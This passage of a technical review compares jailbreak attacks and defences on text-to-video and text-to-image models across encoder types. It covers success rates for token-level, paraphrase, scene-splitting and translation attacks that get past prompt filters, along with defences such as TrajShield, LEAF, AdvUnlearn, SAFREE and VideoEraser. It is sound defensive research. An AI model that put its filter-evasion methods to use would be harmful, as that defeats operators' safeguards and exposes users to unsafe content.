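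Rewriting the prompt would further reduce the optimized tokens' influence through CLIP. If both encoders receive the rewritten prompt, CLIP no longer gets those tokens, and its 77-token limit cuts off the end of a long rewrite.

Diffusers makes this easy to test because it accepts a separate prompt for each encoder. Researchers could take strings already optimized on CLIP to produce the Eiffel Tower and compare four combinations.

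| Prompt for Llama | Prompt for CLIP | What the rate of towers would show |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | How often towers appear anyway |
| Neutral | Optimized | The effect of the CLIP path alone |
| Optimized | Neutral | The effect of the Llama path alone |
| Optimized | Optimized | The combined effect |

If towers appeared mainly when CLIP received the optimized string, Ring-A-Bell's success on HunyuanVideo could be due partly to the shared CLIP encoder rather than to transfer from CLIP to a language model. The same strings should then work less well on HunyuanVideo 1.5, although its new main encoder and denoiser could also cause a drop.

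## Paraphrase attacks on video models with different encoders

The trade-off hypothesis also predicts that a video model whose encoder understands language well will more often generate content that a prompt only implies. Fluent attacks on models with T5, umT5 and language-model encoders give this prediction little support. On models without filters, how well paraphrases do relative to plain requests is about the same for every encoder. Paraphrases gain much more on commercial services, which have filters and don't disclose their encoders.

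### What the model has to infer

Suppose an operator blocks videos of cakes, and a user writes, "Everyone starts singing as the lights go down, and a girl leans over the table, takes a deep breath and blows." Most readers would picture a birthday cake with candles, although the prompt mentions neither. The video will show a cake only if some part of the model makes the same inference.

A language-model encoder may well make this inference. It is trained to predict the next words, and "out the candles" is a likely continuation, so the vector for "blows" probably contains information about candles. The vector for "table" doesn't depend on later words, but the singing and dim lights mentioned earlier already suggest a birthday.

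CLIP would represent the people, the table and the dark room. It might represent the cake too, because people often leave out of a caption what the photo makes obvious, so CLIP learns to match some captions that don't mention cake to photos of cakes. The encoders should therefore differ in degree, with a language model doing better when the clue lies in how several events relate to each other.

The denoiser could also add the cake. If many of its training videos of people singing in the dark showed birthday cakes, it can learn the connection even when the embedding contains nothing about cakes. *VEIL* (Ying, Chen et al., 2025) explains its attack in roughly this way, arguing that video models learn which sights go with which sounds and film styles. This argument doesn't depend on the type of encoder.

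Researchers could test the encoder without generating videos by training a simple classifier to detect cakes from the embeddings of prompts that name a cake, then trying it on prompts that only imply one. Attack studies judge finished videos, so their results combine the effects of the encoder and the denoiser.

### Success rates by model

Ying and colleagues tested seven models on 700 unsafe requests from the public T2VSafetyBench collection, 50 in each of 14 categories. They compared the direct requests with three attacks. Ring-A-Bell is the token-level attack, DACA is a paraphrase attack that replaces sensitive descriptions with indirect ones, and VEIL hints at the content through sounds and visual style. They used GPT-4 to judge one frame per second of each five-second clip.

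Three later studies add other paraphrase attacks:

- Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Two Frames Matter*, propose TFM, which describes only the start and end of a scene and leaves the model to fill in the rest.
- Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TrajShield*, tested newer services on SceneSplit, which spreads a request over several harmless-looking scenes. They also tested SPARK, the new name of VEIL, under which *Between Safe Boundaries* (2026) cites it as well.
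- Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TempQ-Jail*, put a prompt filter in front of CogVideoX-5B and counted an attack as successful if any of ten tries worked. Their comparison includes T2V-OptJail (2025), which uses a language model to search for wordings that pass the filter and keep the meaning.

All rates in the table are percentages.

| Study | Model | Text encoder | Direct request | Token-level (Ring-A-Bell) | Paraphrase | Judge |
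|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Wan 2.1, 1.3B | umT5 | 42 | 8 | DACA 30, VEIL 45 | GPT-4 |
| Ying and colleagues | CogVideoX-5B | T5 | 47 | 27 | DACA 35, VEIL 50 | GPT-4 |
| Ying and colleagues | HunyuanVideo | language model and CLIP | 49 | 24 | DACA 36, VEIL 55 | GPT-4 |
| Ying and colleagues | Pixverse V5 | undisclosed | 28 | 15 | DACA 29, VEIL 52 | GPT-4 |
| Ying and colleagues | Hailuo 02 | undisclosed | 33 | 28 | DACA 31, VEIL 60 | GPT-4 |
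| Ying and colleagues | Kling 2.1 | undisclosed | 35 | 24 | DACA 33, VEIL 58 | GPT-4 |
| Ying and colleagues | Seedance 1.0 Pro | undisclosed | 34 | 15 | DACA 27, VEIL 52 | GPT-4 |
| Chen and colleagues | the same four services | undisclosed | 28–35 | 15–28 | VEIL 44–48, TFM 45–60 | GPT-4o |
| Zou and colleagues | Sora 2 | undisclosed | 91 | – | SceneSplit 93, SPARK 95 | GPT-4o |
| Fang and colleagues | CogVideoX-5B with a filter | T5 | – | – | T2V-OptJail 77, DACA 73, SceneSplit 36, TFM 27, SPARK 26 | one evaluator for all attacks |

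These rates are comparable only within a study. For Kling 2.1, direct requests from the same collection succeeded 35% of the time in Ying and colleagues' test and 51% in Zou and colleagues'. *T2VShield* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates with the collection's attack prompts of 76% for Kling, and of 56% for CogVideoX and 53% for Open-Sora, which both use T5. These averages combine different kinds of attack, so they can't show whether paraphrases worked better than odd tokens.

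#### The three open models

VEIL's success rate is 45% on Wan, 50% on CogVideoX and 55% on HunyuanVideo. HunyuanVideo, the model with the language-model encoder, has the highest rate, as the hypothesis predicts, but it is also the most likely to carry out a direct request. The ratio of VEIL's success rate to the direct-request rate is 1.07 for Wan, 1.06 for CogVideoX and 1.12 for HunyuanVideo. HunyuanVideo's ratio is higher because VEIL gains 6 points over direct requests on it, compared with 3 on each of the other models, and each rate has a margin of error of about ±4 points.

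VEIL also adapts to its target. It generates up to nine videos per request and stops when one succeeds, which gives it an advantage over a direct request that gets only one attempt.

DACA allows a cleaner comparison because it rewrites a request without feedback from the video model. It succeeded 71% as often as direct requests on Wan, 74% as often on CogVideoX and 73% as often on HunyuanVideo. If language-model encoders were much better at recovering indirect meaning, HunyuanVideo, which uses one, should have a clearly higher figure than the other two.

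Ring-A-Bell doesn't follow the predicted order either. Relative to direct requests, it did worst on Wan (19%), while its results on CogVideoX (57%) and HunyuanVideo (49%) were close. Wan's low result conflicts with Xie and colleagues' finding that Ring-A-Bell prompts produced nudity on Wan 2.2 more than twice as often as on CogVideoX-2B. In Ying and colleagues' pornography category, the rate was 34% for Wan and 54% for CogVideoX. The two studies used different versions of both models and probably different prompts, so the disagreement may have little to do with umT5.

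Denoiser size is an alternative explanation here, as it was for HunyuanVideo's high Ring-A-Bell rates. Wan's denoiser is the smallest of the three and HunyuanVideo's is by far the largest, and the success rates for direct requests and for VEIL both rise with denoiser size.

It is also unclear which model produced the HunyuanVideo results. Ying and colleagues list it as "Hunyuan-1.8B-Instruct", which sounds like a small chat model rather than the video model. If they ran a model other than HunyuanVideo, the table's only row for a language-model encoder is wrong.

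### How much filters explain

VEIL beat direct requests by 3 to 6 points on the three open models, which have no filters, and by 18 to 27 points on the four commercial services. The simplest explanation is that the services' filters stop direct requests but not fluent hints, which would happen with any encoder.

Ying and colleagues tested this more directly by having GPT-4 screen prompts before they reached the services. In a sample of 210 requests, direct requests succeeded 1% to 3% of the time with this screening, compared with 2% to 6% for Ring-A-Bell, 4% to 10% for DACA and 14% to 30% for VEIL. VEIL did better largely because GPT-4 classified its wording as harmless.

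Chen and colleagues' results also point to filters. Without the step that replaces sensitive words, TFM's success rate in the pornography category fell from 91% to 33%. When they kept that step but described the whole course of events instead of only its beginning and end, the success rate for sequences of actions fell from 63% to 21%. Filters could be responsible for this too, since a shorter description contains less for them to flag. Chen and colleagues argue instead that the model, given only the beginning and end, fills in what usually happens between them, which would depend heavily on what the denoiser has learned about motion.

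VEIL's gains on Hailuo and Kling don't fit the filter explanation. Ying and colleagues probed the services and concluded that Pixverse and Seedance check both the prompt and the video, while Hailuo and Kling check only the video. If so, Hailuo and Kling have no prompt filter for a fluent hint to evade, yet VEIL gained 27 and 23 points there, compared with 24 and 18 on Pixverse and Seedance. Hints may lead to less explicit frames, which pass the service's video check but which GPT-4 still counts as unsafe. Or Hailuo and Kling may reword or filter prompts without telling the user.

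The size of VEIL's advantage on these services is uncertain. Chen and colleagues report success rates of 44% to 48% for VEIL, compared with 52% to 60% in the original paper, which reduces its gain over direct requests to between 10 and 17 points. Their averages for direct requests, Ring-A-Bell and DACA are identical to Ying and colleagues', so they probably reused those results. The two papers and *TrajShield* share several authors, so they don't provide independent confirmation.

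Direct requests to Sora 2 succeeded 91% of the time in Zou and colleagues' test, which left little room for improvement. SceneSplit and SPARK added 3 and 4 percentage points, respectively. OpenAI doesn't disclose Sora's encoder, so its high rates aren't evidence for or against language-model encoders. The same is true of the other services.

### Past the filter, but with a harmless video

Fang and colleagues provide the most useful evidence on whether a model generates what a prompt only hints at, because they recorded where each attempt failed. GPT-4o-mini screened every prompt, and CogVideoX-5B generated videos only from the prompts that passed. They used 70 requests for which every attack could produce at least ten candidate prompts.

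Most attempts got past the filter but produced a safe video (73% for DACA, 84% for SceneSplit and TFM, and 89% for SPARK). These shares somewhat overstate the typical failure rate, because testing stopped once a request had fully succeeded, so difficult requests contributed more attempts. Still, the filter was clearly not the main obstacle. The filter blocked no TFM prompts, yet only about 2% of TFM's attempts met the strictest standard, which also required the unsafe event to last for some time.

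The attacks that mainly reword a request did much better than those that leave more for the model to infer. Within ten tries, T2V-OptJail succeeded for 77% of requests and DACA for 73%, compared with 36% for SceneSplit, 27% for TFM and 26% for SPARK. This would fit if CogVideoX, with its T5 encoder, can follow an indirect description but often misses an implication. In the cake example, it might draw the cake from "a round dessert with small flames on top" but not from the singing and the deep breath.

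Another possible reason is that the hints were so vague that no model would have produced the intended content, or that the denoiser failed to use information that T5 supplied. Fang and colleagues' implementations may also favor some attacks. Fang's coauthor Jiayang Liu is the lead author of T2V-OptJail, the strongest of the earlier attacks at ten tries. VEIL reports 50% on an unfiltered CogVideoX-5B, nearly twice what SPARK achieved here. The filter can't account for much of that gap, since nearly all of SPARK's prompts passed it.

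Running the same prompts on a model with a language-model encoder would help show whether better language understanding matters. If it does, the success rate should rise more for hints than for rewordings, whereas a better denoiser should raise both. A larger rise for hints would still leave some doubt, because a newer denoiser may also have learned more about how events usually unfold.

### When the attack is a translation

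An encoder can also fail to capture the meaning of a fluent prompt because it doesn't support the language. In *SafeGen-Bench*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) translated English prompts into Chinese and gave them to models that generate a video from a prompt and a starting image. GPT-4o scored how unsafe the videos were, from 0 to 100.

CogVideoX's score fell from 70.8 to 32.0 for prompts about self-harm and from 30.6 to 1.3 for misinformation. Open-Sora-Plan's scores hardly changed for self-harm (36.4 to 37.7) and fell slightly for misinformation (20.6 to 16.4). Ma and colleagues attribute the overall decline to the models' poor understanding of text. The choice of encoder may be a more specific reason, since CogVideoX uses T5, which was trained mostly on English, while Open-Sora-Plan uses the multilingual mT5.

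Translating the prompts into Chinese also helped them get past a filter. LLaMA-Guard, a language model trained to detect unsafe text, caught 35% of the English self-harm prompts but only 9% of the Chinese ones. On Open-Sora-Plan, an attacker could therefore avoid most of the filtering and still get videos that were at least as unsafe.

This is the best evidence in these studies that an encoder's command of language can make a fluent attack work. However, it covers only two categories with about 40 prompts each, and the models' denoisers may have been trained on different numbers of Chinese captions. The starting image also supplies part of the content. Because a translated prompt is still explicit, the result shows that an encoder has to know the language, but it doesn't show that a better encoder draws more inferences.

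### Do the prompts transfer?

VEIL searches for new prompts on each model, so its results on seven models come from separate attacks. Ying and colleagues don't report how a prompt found on CogVideoX performs on HunyuanVideo or Kling.

DACA and TFM come closer to a transfer test, because neither needs feedback from the video model, so the same rewritten prompts can be used on every model. DACA's success rates ranged from 27% to 36% across Ying and colleagues' seven models, and TFM's from 45% to 60% across four services. These narrow ranges suggest that the success of fluent prompts depends little on the encoder. Ring-A-Bell's success rates varied more, from 8% to 28%.

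But there is no original target to compare with. A proper test, as with Li and colleagues' added words, would take prompts found on CogVideoX and run them on Open-Sora and on models with other encoders. For VEIL's prompts, the test would also need to adjust for how often each model carries out direct requests.

### Working out the meaning before encoding

Defenders can use a language model to infer what a prompt implies and rewrite it before it reaches the text encoder. The defence then depends on how well the language model, rather than the encoder, interprets the prompt. It also works with closed services.

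TrajShield, Zou and colleagues' defence, does this in three stages. A language model first separates the fixed parts of the scene from the action, and describes the action as a beginning, a middle and an end, filling in whatever the prompt leaves out. It then gives each moment k three risk scores between 0 and 1: how objectionable the moment is by itself, how much the change from the previous moment escalates towards something objectionable, and where the action seems to be heading. The highest score counts:

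r_k = max(content, transition, prospect)

Rewriting starts at the earliest moment with a score above a threshold. In the cake example, the middle moment, when the girl leans over the table, might score 0.1 for content, 0.3 for transition and 0.8 for prospect. With a threshold of 0.5, the maximum of 0.8 triggers a rewrite, while the average of 0.4 would not. The rewritten prompt keeps the singing, the dark room and the girl, but now she picks up a party horn and blows into it.

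Across the six services that Zou and colleagues tested, this lowered the average success rate of direct requests from 70% to 18%. The comparison with simpler defences on three of the services shows how little a filter for individual words achieves:

- **Keyword list.** The success rate was 62% on Pixverse, 59% on Veo and 82% on Sora.
- **Toxicity classifier.** It was 46%, 35% and 68%.
- **Ordinary rewriting by a language model.** It was 31%, 42% and 52%.
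- **TrajShield.** It was 16%, 16% and 21%.

Paraphrase attacks also mostly failed against TrajShield. With the defence on, SPARK succeeded 13% of the time on Seedance and 18% on Kling, and success rates for all the attacks tested ranged from about 6% to 21%. The choice of language model made only a modest difference. Across the five models tested on Kling, the average success rate over the 14 categories ranged from 16% with GPT-4o to 20% with Kimi K2.

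Zou and colleagues used 300 descriptions of everyday activities to test whether TrajShield reduces video quality. The similarity between prompt and video barely changed on Pixverse (0.719 before, 0.717 after) and Sora (0.715 and 0.716), but fell from 0.717 to 0.701 on Veo. TrajShield is supposed to leave safe prompts unchanged, so a real drop would mean that it had rewritten some of them unnecessarily. The share of everyday prompts that it rewrites would measure its effect on safe prompts more directly.

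Liang and colleagues' T2VShield combines prompt rewriting with a check of the finished video. On Open-Sora, it lowered the success rate of attack prompts from 53% to 17% in the main test, although a later test of its components gives 22% for the complete system. In that later test, asking the vision-language model LLaVA to clean up the prompts left the rate at 51%. Making it reason step by step about the hidden intent lowered the rate to 45%, and giving it similar safe and unsafe examples lowered it to 30%. The video check accounted for the remaining drop to 22%.

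The complete defence took about 17 seconds per prompt on an H100 graphics card. That is far slower than a keyword list but adds only about 2% to the 15 minutes that Linum v2 needs for a five-second clip. On Open-Sora, the defence didn't measurably reduce quality on everyday prompts.

The rewriter's ability mattered more for T2VShield than for TrajShield. Under T2VShield, attacks succeeded 34% of the time when a two-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrote the prompts and 18% of the time when DeepSeek did. A rewriter with better language understanding helps the defender here, but there is little evidence in the data that an encoder with better language understanding helps attackers.

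A rewriter meant only to improve the picture, like HunyuanVideo's, could have the opposite effect. It might well add "a birthday cake with lit candles" to the prompt about the girl and the singing, which would give a weak encoder the detail the user had left out.

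## Defences placed in the encoder

If attacks transfer between models because the models share a text encoder, repairing that encoder should protect every model that uses it. Liu and Tan gave a small example of this when they removed the Eiffel Tower from LaVie's clips by altering the text encoder, but they tested it only on ordinary prompts. Other researchers have retrained CLIP to withstand attacks, edited its output or used that output to detect attacks. Their results suggest that a repair carries over to other models, but often only partly, because the denoiser affects how much protection it gives.

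### Teaching CLIP to ignore changed characters

*Robustness in Both Domains* presents LEAF, which retrains CLIP's text encoder so that a prompt with a few changed characters gets nearly the same embedding as the intact prompt. If f is the original encoder and f_θ the retrained one, LEAF looks for weights θ that minimize

sum over captions S of: max over S′ of ‖f(S) − f_θ(S′)‖², where d(S, S′) ≤ k

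Here d is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns S into S′. "Kite" is at distance 1 from both "kote" and "kites". Because of the maximum, training uses the most damaging variant the search can find, with k set to 1. The denoiser needs no retraining because the target f(S) comes from the original encoder.

Trying every variant of every caption would take too long. LEAF tries a space at each of 50 random positions, keeps the position where the space moves the embedding furthest, and then tries 50 random characters there. This search takes about 3 seconds for 128 captions, compared with 118 seconds for a more thorough search that made the encoder about equally robust.

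Even a one-character edit can change the meaning, as when "bear" becomes "beer", so LEAF rejects variants that contain a new English word. CLIP's accuracy at recognizing images was 72.6% with this rule and 65.5% without it.

The researchers put the retrained encoders into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, replacing both of SDXL's encoders. They then ran a new attack on each encoder, searching for the character changes that most lowered the cosine similarity between the summary vectors of the original and changed prompts. The table gives the CLIP similarity between the generated image and the original caption, taken from the photo collection MS-COCO.

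| Changed characters | SD 1.5, original | SD 1.5, LEAF | SDXL, original | SDXL, LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.50 | 31.00 | 31.90 | 31.80 |
| 1 | 27.53 | 27.96 | 28.33 | 29.37 |
| 2 | 22.96 | 25.23 | 24.65 | 27.14 |
| 3 | 19.45 | 22.59 | 21.45 | 24.69 |
| 4 | 17.42 | 20.25 | 19.07 | 22.45 |

LEAF lowered scores on clean prompts by 0.5 points for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.1 for SDXL. Changing two characters lowered Stable Diffusion 1.5's score by 8.5 points with the original encoder and 5.8 with LEAF, so LEAF prevented about a third of the loss. On a second set of captions, Flickr30k, the original encoder scored slightly higher than LEAF after one changed character (30.7 against 30.4), because LEAF lowered the clean-prompt score by more than it reduced the loss from the changed character.

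LEAF improved the embeddings much more than the images. When one character was changed, the cosine similarity between the original and altered prompts' embeddings fell to 0.56 with Stable Diffusion 1.5's original encoder, but only to 0.87 with LEAF. LEAF removed about 70% of the shift in the embeddings but only about a quarter of the loss in image score. One likely reason is that LEAF's training compares a single summary vector per caption, while Stable Diffusion's denoiser uses all 77 of the encoder's output vectors.

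LEAF helps against attacks that degrade an image, but it doesn't erase anything. It may even help someone get past a word filter, because a misspelled blocked word isn't on the filter's list and a robust encoder is better at recovering the intended word. Ring-A-Bell strings replace the whole prompt and are far outside the distance limit. Even the original five-character suffix is at distance 5, one more than the largest distance in the table.

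LEAF's tests did not include video models. But the researchers published retrained versions of ViT-L/14, the encoder type used in AnimateDiff and LaVie, and ViT-H/14, the type used in ModelScope. A first test on video would therefore require no training.

### An adversarially trained encoder in four image models

An earlier method, AdvUnlearn, aimed to erase a concept so thoroughly that adversarial prompts couldn't restore it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, alternated between attack and defence. The attack step looks for a prefix that makes the current model generate the erased concept. The defence step then changes the text encoder so that, for the resulting prompt c\*, the denoiser's noise prediction moves towards

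ε₀(∅) − η·(ε₀(c\*) − ε₀(∅))

where ε₀ is the original model's prediction, ∅ is an empty prompt and η sets the strength. This target points away from whatever the original model would have drawn for c\*. A second term keeps the model's predictions for 243 ordinary prompts close to the original ones. Erasing nudity from the encoder without adversarial training or this second term cut the attack success rate to 3.5%, but badly damaged the images (FID rose from 16.7 to 59.1).

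Zhang and colleagues used the full method to train either the encoder or the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The attack success rate was 21.1% when they trained the encoder and 64.8% when they trained the denoiser, at similar image quality. They then moved the trained encoder into three other image models without further training. The attack in the table is UnlearnDiffAtk, which optimizes prompts using the denoiser.

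| Image model | Success, original encoder | Success, AdvUnlearn encoder | Relative reduction | FID before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (used in training) | 100% | 21.1% | 79% | 16.7 → 19.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.7% | 16.2% | 83% | 16.9 → 19.3 |
| DreamShaper | 90.1% | 61.3% | 32% | 23.0 → 27.4 |
| Protogen | 83.1% | 43.0% | 48% | 20.6 → 24.5 |

The protection carried over fully to Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is very similar to version 1.4. On two personalized models, DreamShaper and Protogen, the relative reduction was at most about half as large. Zhang and colleagues call the encoder "still effective" on these models, which overstates the result for DreamShaper, where most attacks still worked. All four models used the same encoder in this test, so the differences probably come from their denoisers.

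Xu and colleagues seem to have run AnimateDiff with a personalized model, so the DreamShaper result may be a better guide to their setup than the Stable Diffusion 1.5 result.

The erased concept also remains in the denoiser. An attack that replaces a word's starting vector with a learned one succeeded 39.4% of the time for nudity and 36% for churches, compared with 6% for UnlearnDiffAtk on churches. Such an attack requires access to the model's internals, and anyone with that access could also restore the original encoder. A repaired encoder can therefore protect a hosted service much better than a model whose weights anyone can download.

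### Projecting a concept out of the embedding

SAFREE leaves the encoder's weights alone and edits the embedding before the denoiser receives it. The operator lists phrases that describe the unwanted concept, and their vectors form the columns of a matrix C. The part of any vector that lies in the space spanned by these phrases is given by the projection

P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

and I − P gives the remainder.

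To find the tokens responsible for the concept, SAFREE leaves out each token in turn, averages the vectors of the rest, and measures how far this average lies from the concept space. If the concept is kites, SAFREE flags "kite" when leaving it out puts the average more than 1% further from the concept space than leaving out other words does. It then removes the concept part from the flagged token's vector and projects the result into a space built from the prompt's averages, to keep it similar to normal input.

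With a single concept phrase c, the removal step turns v into v − (v·c / c·c)·c. The made-up T5 vectors from the earlier word-similarity comparison show how this could go wrong. Their second number represents snow, and the concept to remove is "snow".

| Word | Vector | After removing "snow" |
|---|---|---|
| snow | (10, 2) | (0, 0) |
| blizzard | (4, 2) | (−0.2, 1.2) |
| ladder | (10, 0) | (0.4, −1.9) |

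The projection leaves "blizzard" with more than half of its snow component, and would give "ladder" a large negative one if SAFREE flagged it. The irrelevant first number dominates the direction of "snow", so the projection mostly removes something other than snow.

SAFREE worked about as well with T5 as with CLIP on plain requests. Yoon and colleagues found that it lowered the rate of unsafe sexual content from 51.5% to 18.2% on ZeroScope, which uses CLIP, and from 75.8% to 30.3% on CogVideoX-5B, which uses T5. The relative reductions were 65% and 60% for sexual content, and 29% and 26% for violence. The percentages suggest that the sexual content category had only 33 prompts.

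Results on adversarial prompts differ between models with the same kind of CLIP encoder. The table combines Yoon and colleagues' results for Stable Diffusion with Xu and colleagues' results for AnimateDiff.

| Attack | SD 1.4: without and with SAFREE | AnimateDiff: without and with SAFREE |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell (77 tokens on AnimateDiff) | 83.1% → 11.4% | 92.6% → 57.9% |
| P4D (P4D-N on AnimateDiff) | 98.7% → 38.4% | 78.8% → 57.6% |
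| UnlearnDiffAtk | 69.7% → 28.2% | 55.6% → 41.6% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 95.7% → 58.5% | 65.5% → 39.6% |

SAFREE lowered Ring-A-Bell's success rate by 86% on Stable Diffusion but only 38% on AnimateDiff. For MMA-Diffusion, the reduction was 39% on both. Xu and colleagues' any-frame counting rule may explain some of the difference. They also used SAFREE as a baseline for their own defence and may have tuned it less carefully.

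SAFREE may also be weak because the edit doesn't last long. It applies the edited embedding for a number of denoising steps given by

t′ = 10 · sigmoid(1 − cos(p, p_proj))

where p is the original embedding and p_proj the projected one. Yoon and colleagues describe this as adapting to the prompt, but since the cosine lies between −1 and 1, the rounded result can only be between 5 and 9 steps. For the remaining steps, the denoiser gets the original embedding.

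Finding the right tokens may matter more than the projection. When Yoon and colleagues replaced the flagged tokens' vectors with an empty one, P4D succeeded 43.0% of the time and MMA-Diffusion 51.2%. With the complete method, P4D succeeded less often (38.4%) but MMA-Diffusion succeeded more often (58.5%).

### Using CLIP's summary vector as a filter

A filter can also use the encoder's output to decide whether a prompt is safe. CLIP's tokenizer puts an end-of-text marker after the prompt. The marker's vector serves as a summary of the prompt because it can draw on every word before it and CLIP's training compares it with images. In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a small three-layer network to classify prompts from the vector's 768 numbers. They built their dataset from 9,275 ordinary captions, 8,585 fluent unsafe prompts and 2,000 unsafe prompts with odd tokens, and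 held back a fifth of it for testing.

Placing the classifier in the encoder reduces the mismatch between filter and encoder that attacks such as SneakyPrompt exploit. The classifier was best at catching prompts with odd tokens. It missed practically none of the Ring-A-Bell prompts and 0.46% of the P4D prompts, compared with 2.78% of the SneakyPrompt prompts and 5.48% of the sexual prompts in I2P, which people wrote in ordinary language. It wrongly flagged at most 0.7% of ordinary captions.

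These rates count prompts that get past the classifier, not unsafe images. When a prompt is flagged, SafeGuider searches for words to delete until the classifier accepts the rest, and then generates an image. This removed about 82% of the explicit content for Ring-A-Bell and 83% for I2P. Refusing flagged prompts instead would be safer but would annoy users who had merely worded a request carelessly.

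Qi and colleagues also tested attackers who know about the defence. They adapted MMA-Diffusion to minimize

(1 − δ)·L_content + δ·L_filter

where the first loss is low when the prompt's embedding matches the unwanted content and the second is low when the classifier accepts the prompt. With δ = 1, 7.34% of prompts got past the classifier, but only 13.33% of those produced unsafe images, for an overall success rate of 0.98%. The highest rate was 1.84%, at δ = 0.5. The two goals conflict because removing the signs that the classifier looks for tends to remove the content too.

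The 1.84% is therefore the maximum for the strategies tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4. None of those strategies was an adaptive paraphrase attack, although fluent prompts got past the classifier most often.

#### A counterpart in T5

T5 also puts a marker at the end of the prompt, but nothing in its training requires that marker's vector to summarize the text, because T5 can use the vectors of all the tokens when it learns to fill gaps. The marker's vector may still contain enough information to recognize an unsafe prompt.

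Qi and colleagues tried this on Flux. They reduced the marker's vector from 4,096 numbers to 1,024 and retrained the classifier. Ring-A-Bell's success rate fell from 96.4% to 0.4%, and the rate for I2P's sexual prompts fell from 64.6% to 6.4%. But Flux also uses CLIP, for which they kept the existing classifier. They don't report separate results for the two encoders, so it's unclear how much the T5 classifier contributed.

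A T5 filter may not need a summary vector. Xie and colleagues' linear classifier shows that umT5 encodes the information a filter needs. The filter could average all the token vectors or learn which ones to use. In a language-model encoder, the last token's vector is the closest counterpart to CLIP's summary vector because it can draw on the whole prompt, but the model is trained to use it to predict the next word.

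Qi and colleagues suggest that services could instead run CLIP separately, just for the filter. If the video model uses T5, this would bring back the mismatch between filter and encoder. CLIP would also cut off everything after its 77th token, so an attacker could hide the objectionable part from the filter by putting it at the end of a long prompt.

### Editing the embedding or guiding the denoiser

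Xu and colleagues designed VideoEraser to intervene in both places, and they tested each part separately. Its embedding edit resembles SAFREE's but uses only one vector for the concept and one for the prompt's average. After removing the concept from a flagged token, it projects the result onto the prompt's average, which can put some of the concept back. For example, if the second number in each vector stands for the concept, removing the concept changes a token from (1, 3) to (1, 0). Projecting this onto a prompt average of (1, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5), so the concept is weaker but still there.

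The other part acts on the denoiser's predictions. At each step, the denoiser predicts the noise with no prompt (∅), with the edited prompt p and with the concept e. VideoEraser combines them as

ε = ε(∅) + w·[(ε(p) − ε(∅)) − μ·(ε(e) − ε(∅))]

The last term pushes the video away from the concept. Its weight μ grows during generation and is zero when the predictions for p and e are far apart. Even an odd token string can trigger this defence if the denoiser responds to it as it would to the concept. Generation with the complete defence takes about 1.4 times as long as normal.

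The first three result columns in the table give attack success rates on AnimateDiff for the three Ring-A-Bell sets of 95 prompts. The last two give detection scores for the erased concept and for unrelated concepts when the prompt names them directly.

| Defence | 77 tokens | 38 tokens | 16 tokens | Erased concept | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 93.7% | 95.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
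| Embedding edit | 61.1% | 62.1% | 67.4% | 48.4% | 49.7% |
| Denoiser guidance | 35.8% | 38.9% | 42.1% | 11.9% | 60.2% |
| Both | 26.3% | 34.7% | 28.4% | 3.9% | 58.7% |

Guidance alone prevented far more attacks than the embedding edit alone. Adding the edit to guidance stopped another 9, 4 and 13 prompts out of 95 in the three sets.

The edit alone was also barely selective, lowering the score for the erased concept by 25 points and the score for unrelated concepts by 24. Unrelated concepts scored higher with the edit and guidance together than with the edit alone. Guidance shouldn't restore them, so the figures for the edit alone may not be reliable.

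AdvUnlearn's results seem to conflict with this, since training the encoder worked better than training the denoiser. But AdvUnlearn uses the denoiser's predictions to train the encoder, while VideoEraser's embedding edit does not use them. Using these predictions may matter more than where the defence is applied. If so, an encoder trained with one denoiser can lose much of its protection when paired with another, whereas guidance always uses the target model's own denoiser.

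The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because AdvUnlearn was tested on prompts optimized against the defended model, while Xu and colleagues reused fixed sets of prompts. An attacker who optimized prompts against VideoEraser's guidance might do better than 36%.

### Coverage of video models and newer encoders

The closer a defence comes to being a reusable, repaired encoder, the less testing it has had on video.

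| Defence | Video models with CLIP | Video models with T5 | Video models with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAF | – | – | – |
| AdvUnlearn | – | – | – |
| SafeGuider | – | – | – |
| SAFREE | AnimateDiff, ZeroScope | CogVideoX | HunyuanVideo |
| VideoEraser | AnimateDiff, LaVie, ModelScope, ZeroScope | CogVideoX | HunyuanVideo |

Xu and colleagues tested VideoEraser against attacks on AnimateDiff only, and used plain requests on their other models. The groups that replayed Ring-A-Bell prompts on HunyuanVideo produced the results for that model. In Liao and colleagues' tests, both defences worked less well on HunyuanVideo than on CogVideoX, though the two models differ in their denoisers as well as their encoders.

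Xie and colleagues' CLEAR, which edits one encoder layer in CogVideoX-2B and Wan, is the closest thing to a repaired encoder for T5. Researchers could test whether the repair carries over to another model by putting CogVideoX's edited encoder into Open-Sora, if the two models started with the same T5 weights.

A shared repair will be harder to provide for models with a fine-tuned encoder. LTX-2.5 can't use a standard Gemma 4, so it probably couldn't use a repaired one either, and its developers would have to repeat the repair on their own version. Defences that rewrite the prompt, such as TrajShield and T2VShield, avoid this problem because they don't depend on the encoder's weights.
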